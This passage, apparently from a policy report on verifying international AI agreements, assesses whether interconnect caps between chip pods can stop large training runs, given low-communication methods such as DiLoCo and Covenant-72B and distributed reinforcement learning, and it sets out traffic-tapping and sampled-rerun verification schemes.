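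A single successful run could be due to luck or careful tuning. Charles and colleagues therefore trained models of seven sizes between 35 million and 2.4 billion weights, searching for the best settings each time, and used the results to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion weights. They compared training with one, two, four and eight copies of the model, which synchronized every 30 steps. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training at 35 million weights, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With four copies, the gap fell from 2.0% to 0.3%, and two copies did slightly better than ordinary training from 2.4 billion weights upward. This is probably the best evidence that large models can be trained over slow links, because it suggests that the penalty shrinks as models grow.

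The trend is less smooth for the largest models. Four copies were 0.18% worse than ordinary training at 4 billion weights and 0.29% worse at 10 billion, although the fitted curves imply that they should overtake it at a few billion. Ordinary training may also be too weak a baseline. DiLoCo with a single copy, which saves no traffic, beat it at every size, evidently because the outer step itself helps, and a developer with fast links could use that step too. Compared with the single copy, four copies were about 0.5% worse at 10 billion weights, and eight copies were about 1.5% worse at 2.4 billion.

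These penalties are small for a government determined to train a model. In the fitted curve for ordinary training, loss falls so slowly with size that reducing it by 1.1% takes about a quarter more computation, which a cheater with enough chips could supply.

The Decoupled DiLoCo Team later removed the need for sites to keep pace with one another. In the original method, every site must finish its H steps before any can continue, so one slow or broken site holds up the rest. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the sites send fragments to a central program that runs on ordinary processors. After a short grace period, the program merges whatever has arrived, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text. With eight sites and 1.2 million simulated chips, each failing once a year on average, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could drop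 and re-admit failed chips.

The team compared the two methods on models with up to 9 billion weights, using eight sites and exchanging each fragment every 24 steps. At 9 billion weights, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 68.0% on text benchmarks and ordinary training averaged 67.8%. On image benchmarks, the averages were 55.3% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 56.2% for ordinary training. At 5 billion weights, the gap on images was about two points. Longer training seems to close the gap. A 2-billion-weight model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo scored slightly lower than its ordinary counterpart on both text and images after 26 billion tokens, and slightly higher on both after 1.3 trillion.

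They also ran the method over real distances, training a model with 12 billion weights at eight locations across the United States without reserving extra network capacity. A step took about as long as it did with all the chips in one data centre, because each exchange took no longer than one training step. Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower. The team calls this comparison somewhat contrived, since a developer planning a large run would arrange for better links, but a verifier needs to know how well training works when the links are poor.

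### Covenant-72B

The largest test so far took place outside the big laboratories. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Participants connected over the internet from different places, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Anyone could join or leave. At least 70 took part, though no more than 20 contributed to any one round. Because the organisers could not trust strangers, a program tested whether a sample of the updates improved the model, and left out the bad ones.

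In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then exchanged updates through cloud storage using SparseLoCo. The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. An earlier run over the internet, INTELLECT-1, trained a model with 10 billion weights in 2024. Its participants exchanged updates only every 100 steps, but each exchange took over 8 minutes, and the chips spent about 82% of the time computing.

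The link speeds in the paper are hard to reconcile with these times. At 0.22 bits per weight, an update takes up about 2 GB. Each participant also had to download the other 19 participants' updates, about 38 GB in total. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 110 Mb/s for uploading and 500 Mb/s for downloading. At those speeds, the upload would take almost two and a half minutes and the downloads another ten, which would bring utilisation down to about 62%. If the figures are really megabytes per second, the upload takes 18 seconds and the downloads 76, which is much closer to the reported 70 seconds. In that case, participants had connections of roughly 1 Gb/s up and 4 Gb/s down, which is still slow for training but far faster than home internet.

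The average traffic does not depend on this question. A participant sent 2 GB and received 38 GB in a round of about 21 minutes, an average of 1.6 MB/s (13 Mb/s) out and 30 MB/s (240 Mb/s) in. Incoming traffic is higher because every participant fetches every other participant's update, so it grows with the number of copies.

The finished model, Covenant-72B, is respectable. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.1%, compared with 65.5% for K2, an open model with 65 billion weights trained in an ordinary cluster, and 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a text, it scored 80.6%, behind K2 at 82.9% and LLaMA-2 at 84.3%. K2 and LLaMA-2 were trained on more text, 1.4 and 2 trillion tokens respectively. But the data and training recipes also differed, and nobody trained the same model on the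 same data in the ordinary way. The comparison therefore shows that the method can produce a competent model of this size, but not how much the method reduced its quality. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, so matching it is a modest achievement by the standards of 2026.

| Run | Weights | Copies | Inner steps | Traffic saved | Compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (2023) | 150 million | 8 | 500 | 500 times | perplexity 15.02 against 15.30 |
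| Streaming DiLoCo (2025) | 1 billion | 2 | 100 | 400 times | loss 2.45 in both |
| DiLoCo scaling laws (2025) | 10 billion | 4 | 30 | over 100 times | loss 0.29% higher |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 9 billion | 8 | 24 | at least 24 times | text equal, images 0.9 points lower |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | up to 20 | 30 | about 2,200 times | no matched run |

The figure for Covenant-72B compares what a participant sends with what it would send if it shared 16-bit gradients at every step. The scaling-law runs saved more communication than their 30 inner steps alone would explain, because DiLoCo's larger batches also reduce the total number of steps.

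### What the savings cost

Model quality suffers if the sites wait too long between exchanges. In the 2023 experiments, copies that exchanged every 1,000 steps ended with 2.9% higher perplexity than copies that exchanged every 50. Charles and colleagues tried intervals of up to 300 steps and also found that loss rises with the interval, though less steeply for larger models.

The reason is that the copies drift apart. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified version of the method in which both optimisers are plain gradient descent, and shows that the average squared distance between two copies is at most 2η²σ²H, where η is the inner learning rate and σ² measures the random noise in the gradients. This limit grows in proportion to H, much as the squared distance of a random walk grows with the number of steps. A global exchange resets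 the distance to zero, but the chips have to wait for it, and the slowest link determines how long. The researchers propose an approximate exchange that runs in the background, plus an optional smaller one that the chips do wait for. In tests on models of up to about 1.5 billion weights, this kept the chips considerably busier than DiLoCo did, and the models learned about as well or slightly less well. Relying more on background exchange reduced waiting, but the copies agreed less, which made training less stable.

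Adding copies causes a different problem. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team observed that the pseudo-gradients of different sites point in almost unrelated directions. Averaging M such vectors of equal length gives a vector shorter by a factor of about √M, so with 16 sites the model moves only a quarter as far per round as a single site would have moved it. The team therefore averages the lengths and directions separately and then restores the length. With 16 sites, this raised the average score on image tasks from 28.2% to 33.6% and on text tasks from 52.7% to 54.5%. Sixteen sites still did slightly worse than eight, but the team expects larger models and more data to reduce the gap.

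The 2023 experiments had already shown diminishing returns from adding copies. With the number of steps fixed, going from eight copies to 64 used eight times as much computation but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. Not all of this is due to drift, since ordinary training also gains less and less as batches grow.

The number of copies matters a great deal for a cap between pods. In the experiments described here, no model with more than a billion weights had more than 20 copies. A trainer who repeated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B run in pods of 128 chips would need more than a hundred copies, and nobody has shown that the methods work well with that many. If the slow links instead connect a handful of large data centres, a few copies are enough, and the published results apply much more directly.

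Memory is another limit, because every site must hold the whole model and its optimiser's records. For a model with 100 billion weights, these take up about 1.1 terabytes before activations. DiLoCo also needs the weights from the start of the round and the outer optimiser's records, which add two thirds to this. Streaming reduces the extra to about 2% of the chips' fast memory, because only one fragment has to be there at a time and the rest can be kept in ordinary memory. Each site still needs a full copy of the model, which a large data centre can hold easily but a small pod may have trouble holding. Pipeline and tensor parallelism would avoid that requirement, but Kryś and colleagues list as an open question whether savings like DiLoCo's are possible with them.

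The most pessimistic result comes from *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), which used nanochat, a small open-source program that covers every stage from pretraining to a usable chatbot. Acker, Becker and colleagues trained a model with 550 million weights on eight chips, which communicated every 100 steps during pretraining. Pretraining went smoothly, though with a higher loss than ordinary training. After further training on conversations and instructions, the model scored 24.7% on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers, while the model trained the ordinary way scored 33.0%. Switching to ordinary training after pretraining did not help (24.5%). Acker and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo had damaged the model's internal representations in a way that later training could not repair.

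If that were true in general, low-communication training would be of little use to a cheater, but the experiment probably implemented the method poorly. Acker and colleagues report a pretraining loss 0.15 to 0.20 higher than ordinary training, which they regard as consistent with the scaling-law study. In that study, eight copies of a model of the same size were only 0.045 behind, with an exchange every 30 steps. Acker and colleagues used a longer interval, which may explain part of the difference but hardly all of it. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team also says that Acker and colleagues' model was already worse before the later stages of training began. When the team put its own 5-billion-weight models through identical further training, the one trained with Decoupled DiLoCo scored 35.4% on a test of school mathematics, against 23.8% for the ordinary one. It scored lower on a harder version of MMLU,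 18.6% against 21.4%.

The chat version of Covenant-72B did not collapse either. It scored 67.4% on MMLU, almost the same as K2's chat version. It was much better than K2's at following instructions but 15 points worse at school mathematics. Using these methods badly can evidently ruin a model, but if pretraining goes well, the later stages of training seem to carry no special risk.

### The distance to the frontier

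Covenant-72B is still a small run. Meta's cluster did the same amount of arithmetic in about 21 hours when training Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024. Three months at that pace would be roughly 100 times as much arithmetic. Lucid Computing estimates that Anthropic's Claude Fable has about 80 times as many weights as Covenant-72B.

The run is also too small for a cap on communication between pods to prevent. Its 20 participants had about 160 chips in total, not many more than the 128 in one of Scher and Thiergart's pods. A single such pod of H100s, with no outside connection, could do 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP in under four months.

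Training runs conducted over the internet are growing quickly. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which finished about fifteen months earlier. That is slightly faster than the four- to fivefold yearly growth in frontier training that Kryś and colleagues cite from a 2024 estimate, but two runs are too few to establish a trend. Even at this rate, internet runs would take decades to catch up with frontier runs.

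The size of the gap reflects who owns chips more than it reflects the algorithms. Volunteers with a few servers each don't have enough chips for a frontier run, however well the method works. A state or large company with several big data centres does, and it could use the method between sites and fast links within each one. The experiments with up to 10 billion weights give some reason to expect this to work, but no public test of the methods has come close to frontier scale.

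### What follows for the proposed caps

Kryś and colleagues conclude that low-communication training weakens rules that assume a large run must take place in one large, visible cluster. Such runs would be harder for authorities to detect, and those without a central coordinator would be harder to stop. Some kinds of fast link would also matter less. But they expect export controls on chips to remain useful for the foreseeable future, because a run spread over many sites needs at least as much computation as one in a single place, so whoever has the most chips keeps the advantage. They suggest that regulators who want finer control over training look at the networking equipment inside servers and the speed of chip memory, because low-communication methods don't reduce the need for either.

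A defender of interconnect limits can accept most of this, because the experiments show that training works over ordinary or good internet connections, and the proposed caps are much lower. Scher and Thiergart suggest 1 Mb/s, whereas typical home internet has an upload speed of 60 Mb/s. A participant in Covenant-72B sent data at 13 times that cap on average and received it at about 240 times the cap. In the Decoupled DiLoCo Team's simulations, even a model with 5 billion weights needed about 170 Mb/s for 95% utilisation, with eight data centres, 4-bit updates and steps of 5 seconds.

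Larger pods would produce more traffic than Covenant-72B's participants, because they compute faster. If pods of 128 H100s trained Llama 3.1 405B with the same compression and the same 30 inner steps, each would send about 480 Mb/s. Exchanging updates every 300 steps would cut this to 48 Mb/s, but no one has combined that interval with such strong compression on a large model.

The results count more strongly against looser limits. Lucid Computing's limit of 1 Gb/s per pod is several times Covenant-72B's average traffic, so that design depends almost entirely on its pods being small. Ordinary long-distance connections between data centres offer a verifier no protection.

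Scher and Thiergart's cap also leaves some room for progress. They assumed that a trainer could reduce traffic by a factor of 10,000, and Covenant-72B achieved about 2,200. But a further four- to fivefold improvement would use up that allowance, and any gain beyond it would reduce the hundredfold slowdown that the cap is supposed to impose.

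## The case that caps do little against reinforcement learning

The proposed caps target pretraining, but most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating rollouts, which pods can do separately. Only a smaller group of chips has to compute gradients. If developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, a cap could slow pretraining and still leave a good deal of AI development unaffected.

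Developers have moved toward reinforcement learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of pretraining, after which the leading companies began training pretrained models much further with reinforcement learning. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from later training alone. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is better at many useful tasks such as coding and search.

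### How much computation goes to reinforcement learning

Public evidence on the largest developers is poor, and Epoch AI calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin. The clearest figures come from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company scaled up reinforcement learning by a factor of 20 on an existing base model, and that this later training used more computation than the base model's pretraining. Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's own training at 85% of the total computation for a successor, Composer 2.5. Composer is a specialised coding model, so these shares may well be higher than usual.

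Research on how best to divide a training budget gives lower figures. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% at 50 million weights to 28% at 680 million. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) gives pretraining the largest share, while the share for reinforcement learning first rises and then falls as the budget grows. Reinforcement learning is too large to ignore, but a verifier shouldn't assume that pretraining has become a minor part of training.

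### What moves between the machines

When training and inference run on different machines, each step begins with the training cluster sending its current weights to the inference pods. The pods send back several rollouts for each task, with scores from a program that, for example, checks an answer or runs tests on code. The cluster then updates the weights.

Suppose each training step for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, uses 4,096 rollouts of 10,000 tokens. At two bytes per token, the rollouts take up 82 MB in total, and the scores add almost nothing. At one byte each, the new weights take up 671 GB, about 8,000 times as much. Every pod needs a copy of these weights, but the pods send nothing to one another.

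The usual claim that rollouts are as small as ordinary answers holds only for some training methods. In a mixture-of-experts model, the inference software and the training software can pick different experts for the same token, which makes training less stable. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a remedy in which the pods also report which experts they used. DeepSeek-R1 picks 8 of 256 experts in each of 58 layers, so reporting them would add 464 bytes per token. A pod writing 8,000 tokens per second, Scher and Thiergart's estimate for 128 H100s, would then send 3.7 MB/s before compression, 30 times their cap.

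### Runs across distant machines

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large public test of reinforcement learning over the internet. A central cluster trained a model with 32 billion weights while volunteers around the world generated the rollouts. Relay servers sent the volunteers each new set of weights, which took up 62 GB and arrived in 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mb/s. A program checked that the volunteers had used the right model.

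The training cluster learned from rollouts generated by a version of the model two steps old, so it did not have to wait for new weights to reach the volunteers. Researchers call such rollouts off-policy, and too long a delay can make training unstable. In an earlier test on a model with 1.5 billion weights, delays of up to four steps did no visible harm. The method kept the chips busy, and the volunteers did about 4.5 times as much computation as the training cluster.

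INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8% on a mathematics competition, only slightly above the 76.6% of the model it started from, and did about two points worse than that model on following instructions. The starting model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement.

Later systems send far less data, because a single step of reinforcement learning changes very few of the stored weights. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) attribute this to rounding. Inference usually runs on weights in a 16-bit format that keeps only about eight significant binary digits, so a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size tends to be rounded away. Reinforcement learning uses such small steps that about 99% of weights stay exactly the same. The training cluster keeps a more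 precise copy, in which small changes add up until they are large enough to alter the 16-bit weights.

The trainer can therefore send only the changed values, with no loss. In a run over the public internet, Miahi and Belilovsky cut the update for a model with 7 billion weights from 14 GB to 108 MB, a factor of about 130. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a reduction of about 100 times. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) lists several other similar systems, including SparrowRL, which works over ordinary long-distance networks.

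Cursor used this method for Composer 2, which has about a trillion weights. The inference clusters were in the United States and Europe and had no direct connection to the training cluster. They fetched updates of only "a handful of gigabytes" each from cloud storage. They could load new weights in the middle of a rollout, which kept the delay short. On Cursor's own coding benchmark, the model's score rose from 36.0% to 61.3%, although part of this gain came from extra pretraining on code.

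*NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the transfers more closely. In six models, between 0.6% and 1.2% of weights changed per step at the start of training. In two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the rate later reached about 2%. Sending a full copy of a trillion-weight model between two of Amazon's cloud regions took 87.5 minutes. Sending an update took 2.5 to 5 minutes, even when the researchers made 3 to 5% of the weights change.

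### Clymer's conclusion

The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer concluded in 2026 that caps alone would hardly slow training. A developer could generate rollouts on the capped pods and would need only a much smaller number of well-connected chips outside the caps to compute the updates. Clymer also expects developers to find ways to compress updates further and exchange them less often.

Clymer thinks any one of three stricter measures would probably make training impractical with current algorithms. The verifier could establish that the declared work takes up nearly all of a pod's computation or memory, leaving little for anything else. It could have the pods' memory wiped every few minutes. Or it could use recomputation precise enough to explain almost all of the output. Clymer guesses that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that work under such measures, unless AI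 greatly speeds up the research. Clymer was at first unsure whether anyone could build these measures at short notice, but later came to think so.

The analysis took about a week and relies on rough estimates. It also assumes that some well-connected chips escape the limits, so its conclusion depends partly on how well inspection works. Defenders of caps can reply that new weights still have to reach the pods, that someone must first pretrain a strong base model, and that computing the updates still takes a tightly linked cluster.

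### Getting new weights to the pods

At 1 Mb/s, a pod would need about 62 days to receive DeepSeek-R1's 671 GB of weights. Miahi and Belilovsky trained for 400 steps, and sending the full weights at each step would take 68 years. If a developer had to do this, a strict cap would stop reinforcement learning as effectively as it stops pretraining.

Sending only the changes removes most of this obstacle. The table applies Miahi and Belilovsky's 130-fold reduction to DeepSeek-R1 and includes Lucid Computing's looser cap of 1 Gb/s.

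| Data for one step | Size | At 1 Mb/s | At 1 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rollouts, as plain tokens | 82 MB | 11 minutes | under 1 second |
| Full weights, one byte each | 671 GB | 62 days | 1.5 hours |
| Full weights, two bytes each | 1,342 GB | 124 days | 3 hours |
| Changed weights only | about 10 GB | 23 hours | 83 seconds |

At 23 hours per update, 400 steps would take a little over a year. How much slower that is depends on how long a step would take without the cap. Jiang and colleagues cite figures for Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. Generating the rollouts took 12,202 seconds, or 87% of a step, so a whole step lasted almost four hours. The cap would make a run at that pace about six times slower, whereas Scher and Thiergart want a factor of a hundred. A developer could also update the pods less often. Miahi and Belilovsky found that over 98% of weights were still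 unchanged after eight steps, so one update could cover all eight and be at most about twice the size of an update for a single step. However, the rollouts would then lag by more steps than Jaghouar and colleagues tested.

The looser cap offers almost no protection, since an update would pass in under two minutes. If the equipment also switches to high speed every 48 hours to load models, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, a complete new set of weights can arrive about once every twelve of Kimi K2's steps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention a stricter arrangement, in which a trusted server admits only approved weights. That would block a complete set of unapproved weights, but not smaller updates that fit under the ordinary cap.

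LoRA (low-rank adaptation) can make updates smaller still. The trainer freezes the model and trains a small add-on for some of its weight matrices. For an m × n matrix, the add-on is the product of an m × r matrix and an r × n matrix, which together contain r × (m + n) numbers instead of m × n. With r = 16, an update to one of DeepSeek-R1's expert matrices (7,168 by 2,048) takes about 147,000 numbers instead of 14.7 million.

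The saving depends on where the trainer puts the add-ons. DeepSeek-R1 has so many experts that add-ons for all of them would take up about 13 GB, slightly more than the changed weights. Add-ons for only the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, would total about 0.2 GB and take 26 minutes to send over a 1 Mb/s link, so a cap at that level would cause hardly any delay.

It is much less certain that such a small add-on can learn as much as full training in a frontier run. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also name LoRA as a method that may escape their limits, but they did not test it. Cursor updated every weight in Composer 2. Until someone tests LoRA in runs of that size, a verifier cannot count on slow weight transfers to stop reinforcement learning.

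### The need for a base model

Reinforcement learning improves a model that can already do something useful. If an agreement prevents new large pretraining runs, developers will have to work with the base models that exist when it begins. But there are many of these, and some are public. For example, Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

A fixed base model would probably limit progress eventually. In tests on a smaller model, Cursor found that lower prediction error before reinforcement learning led to higher scores afterwards. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* likewise finds that better pretraining makes it worth spending a larger share of the remaining budget on reinforcement learning. Developers seem to agree. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed its pretraining problems, and Cursor is now training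 a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computation.

OpenAI kept improving models built on GPT-4o for 18 months, which suggests that developers can make a good deal of progress without a new base model. Under an agreement meant to gain a year or two, models might keep improving for most of that time. Over a longer period, the lack of new base models should matter more.

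### Where the updates are computed

The training side of reinforcement learning still has to run backward passes and combine gradients. If every pod is capped and no other large cluster is available, a single pod or several pods that communicate slowly must compute the updates.

A single pod may have enough memory to train today's models. At 16 bytes per weight, training DeepSeek-R1 takes about 10.7 TB before activations, which would fit in one of Lucid Computing's 13.5 TB racks. At INTELLECT-2's ratio of inference to training compute, that pod could use rollouts from four or five others, so the whole run would use five or six times as much computation as the pod could do alone. This weakens the cap, but it doesn't allow thousands of pods to work on one model. Jaghouar and colleagues expect inference to take an even larger share as tasks get harder, which would raise the number of pods that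 could contribute.

Spreading the updates over several pods is harder. Miahi and Belilovsky combined their method with DiLoCo and trained models with up to 7 billion weights on four separate trainers. The models learned about as well as with DiLoCo alone, but the trainers had to exchange updates every four to eight steps because longer intervals made the rollouts too stale. At 7 billion weights, each exchange was 1.77 GB per trainer. At the same compression, an exchange for DeepSeek-R1 would be over 150 GB, which would take about two weeks to send at 1 Mb/s for every eight steps of training.

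For full training, then, the best of the three replies is that training needs a tightly linked cluster, provided that the verifier has found and capped all the large clusters. If some remain uncapped, perhaps for permitted research, the reply fails, because at INTELLECT-2's ratio less than a fifth of the computation has to happen in them. LoRA would also weaken the reply, because it freezes the model's weights and trains only an add-on. Frozen weights need no gradients or optimiser records, so a pod that can serve a model has much of the memory it needs to train the add-on, and pods sharing the work would only have to exchange updates to the add-on.

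### Research in single pods

Much AI research never involves a large run. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training of released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, about $500 million out of $5 billion. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Generating synthetic data is inference, and many experiments use models small enough for one pod, so researchers would only need to send the results over the capped link.

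Clymer suggests that developers could keep improving their algorithms by training thousands of small models in parallel, for instance one about as large as GPT-3 on every rack every few hours. That pace is far too optimistic, because GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which would take a pod of 128 H100s around ten weeks. Much smaller models would still be quick to train, and many useful experiments need nothing larger.

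How useful such work is under a cap depends on whether its results hold for large models. Denain and Wu note that frontier companies spend heavily to find out which ideas work at scale, and the figures they give don't show how much of the remaining 80 to 90% went to experiments too large for one pod. Epoch AI adds that scaling up reinforcement learning takes a lot of testing, especially on larger and newer models. A cap would slow some of that testing, but developers could keep looking for better methods, including ways to train with less communication.

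## The case for checking the content of traffic instead of limiting its volume

A cap on traffic between pods obstructs every large training run, whether or not an agreement forbids it. Two states might prefer to allow such runs under conditions, such as a limit on computation, the exclusion of certain data or a requirement to test the model before release. A cap can't enforce these conditions, because a permitted run needs the same fast links as a forbidden one. Caps also do little to restrict reinforcement learning. Some researchers therefore want to leave the links at full speed and check what the data sent over them was for. The prover declares its work, and the verifier checks that the declaration is true and omits nothing large.

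### Records of a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed such a system for training. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) pauses the work and copies whatever part of the model's weights the chip is holding. The prover stores the copy, and the chip keeps only a hash of it, a short string calculated from the data. The same data always give the same hash, but nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash or, in practice, find different data that match it. If the verifier later asks for the weights behind a hash, the prover can therefore only produce the real ones.

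The verifier can learn little from these weights alone, so the prover also keeps a training transcript. It contains the run's settings and random seed, the training data in the order of use, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the model saved at intervals. The verifier has to establish that the training described in the transcript produced the logged weights. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, trains from the first on the listed data, and checks that the result is close to the second. The verifier does this on a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides accept and that has no outside connection. There, the verifier can also add up the run's computation, search the data for banned material, or test the finished model.

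The weak point of checking content is that the prover could forge the training transcript. Shavit describes the existing tests for false transcripts as heuristic, and researchers have fooled some of them. A state might also spend more on a forgery than the run cost. One defence is to make the prover commit to its settings and data before training starts, when it cannot know which weights the chips will log. This does not easily extend to reinforcement learning, because the rollouts used as training data do not exist before training starts.

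The verifier must also inspect some chips in person to confirm that nobody has disabled the logging. Suppose an agreement bans runs above 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a company owns 100,000 H100s. Weights logged before a run passes the limit are not evidence of a violation, so Shavit's calculation covers runs that reach at least twice the limit. If the training beyond the limit takes a month, it occupies about 49,000 chips, and 60 random inspections a year would have a 90% chance of catching it. Like a cap, the method works best against very large runs. With a limit of 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, the size of GPT-3's training run, the company would face about 24,300 inspections a year.

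Logging on the chip requires security features that many existing chips lack. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. They also doubt that a verifier would trust security features from a rival's suppliers. Network taps partly avoid both problems, because a data centre can add them without replacing its chips, and the verifier can choose who makes them.

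### From a copy of the traffic to a verdict

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a complete system of this kind. It is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and nobody has built the whole system yet. It would work as follows:

1. A tap on every link out of a pod or data centre copies all the traffic.
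2. The tap divides the traffic into groups of packets and computes a hash of each group. It is a simple fixed circuit that runs no software and does not interpret the contents.
3. The hashes leave over an optical fibre that a glass splitter divides in two. Prover and verifier receive the same hashes, and each notes when they arrive. The prover recomputes them to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
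4. The prover keeps the original traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly, together with a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work. It can no longer alter these records unnoticed.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
6. The prover takes the matching data into a sealed auditing environment in its own building. At least three small clusters work there: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each reruns the declared work and checks it against the agreed rules.
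7. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, the result goes to both parties, in a form that reveals little more than whether the work passed.

If the prover cannot supply data that match a hash, it fails the check outright. If the data match but the rerun gives a different output, the parties have to investigate, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. Cankaya considers this ambiguity a serious problem, because a cheater could blame every mismatch on a fault, and a verifier who treated every fault as a violation would soon wreck the agreement.

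The system can even use AI chips that the verifier does not trust. A small, simple device gives these chips the inputs of a computation but withholds the output that the prover declared, so they cannot just copy it. The device then compares their output with the declared one.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a more detailed design for the equipment used in the first three steps. The equipment sits where traffic enters and leaves the data centre. Besides hashing, it delays packets to a fixed schedule and overwrites unused or arbitrary parts of their headers, so that neither side can hide messages in the timing or the headers. Both parties contribute to any random numbers this requires. So far the design exists only as a software simulation, which ran at about 39 Mb/s, although other researchers have built hardware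 that cleans packet headers at 100 Gb/s.

### How many records to check

If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, 100 checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one false record, and 300 checks have a 95% chance. If only 0.1% are false, it takes about 3,000 checks to reach 95%. The checks can be spread over time. Ten a day for three months add up to about 900, and a prover with 1% false records would go undetected about once in 8,000 attempts. A single discovery can ruin a state's plan to cheat, because the state also wants to appear compliant.

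As Cankaya points out, the number of checks needed to detect a given false share of the records does not depend on how many chips the prover has. But a limit on training concerns an absolute amount of computation, so a larger fleet requires more checks. At the pace of Llama 3.1 405B's training, 1% of a year's work is about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 100,000 H100s and ten times as much for a million. To hold the larger fleet to the same amount of hidden work, the verifier must detect a false share of 0.1%, which takes ten times as many checks. Even 3,000 checks are few if each covers a single answer from a model.

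Checks take far more compute if each covers a stretch of training. Suppose a developer trains a model like Llama 3.1 405B on one trillion tokens. At 16 million tokens per step, the run takes about 62,500 steps. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the prover would store 625 checkpoints of about 5.7 TB each, or roughly 3,500 TB. A trusted cluster of 128 H100s would need about 21 hours to repeat the 100 steps between two checkpoints. Three hundred such checks would repeat almost half of the run and take the cluster nearly nine months. Thirty checks would take less than four weeks and would still have a 96% chance of exposing a transcript in which 10% of the segments are false. More frequent checkpoints would shorten each check but require more storage.

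The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false record. Some forgeries would be wrong at only a few points, which random sampling would probably miss. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest running tests that need little compute on every segment, in addition to the compute-heavy reruns. In one such test, each checkpoint should show traces of the data listed immediately before it, because a model memorizes the text it has just trained on better than other text.

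### What a verifier could establish

Checking the content of traffic can show which model produced an answer, whereas a cap on volume can show that a pod took no part in a large run that depended on fast outside links. If the agreement includes a list of approved models, the verifier reruns a sample of requests on the declared model, and an answer from a different model will generally not match. The verifier can also check what people used the model for, since the auditing environment has both the prompt and the answer.

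A training transcript that passes the checks shows which data, settings and code the prover used, and how much computation the run took. A verifier could therefore tell whether the run followed a recipe approved under an agreement. The prover can still run the job at full speed, because the splitters on the fibres do not delay the traffic.

Reinforcement learning falls between the two. The verifier can check rollouts, like answers to users, by rerunning them on the declared version of the model. INTELLECT-2's organisers already used a check of this kind on rollouts from volunteers. The verifier can then treat confirmed rollouts as the training data for the next update. One of the stronger defences against forged transcripts is to train on data in a random order that the parties fixed in advance, but rollouts can't follow such an order. Baker and colleagues suggest instead checking how the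 prover generated the data.

Showing that no undeclared work took place is harder. A tap at the edge of the data centre captures neither gradients nor any other traffic that stays inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues accept that their device does not directly prevent hidden work in a data centre. It should, however, stop the results from getting out. A secretly trained model would be of little use to its owner if neither its weights nor its answers could leave without matching a declared job.

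A verifier who wants more than this must account for the chips' time. If the declared jobs would have kept the chips busy for only 60% of the month, the prover has to explain the other 40%. Baker and colleagues warn that estimates of how long jobs should keep chips busy are imprecise, because a chip may run at anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of its theoretical speed, depending on the job. They think checks from outside the chip are mainly suitable for agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

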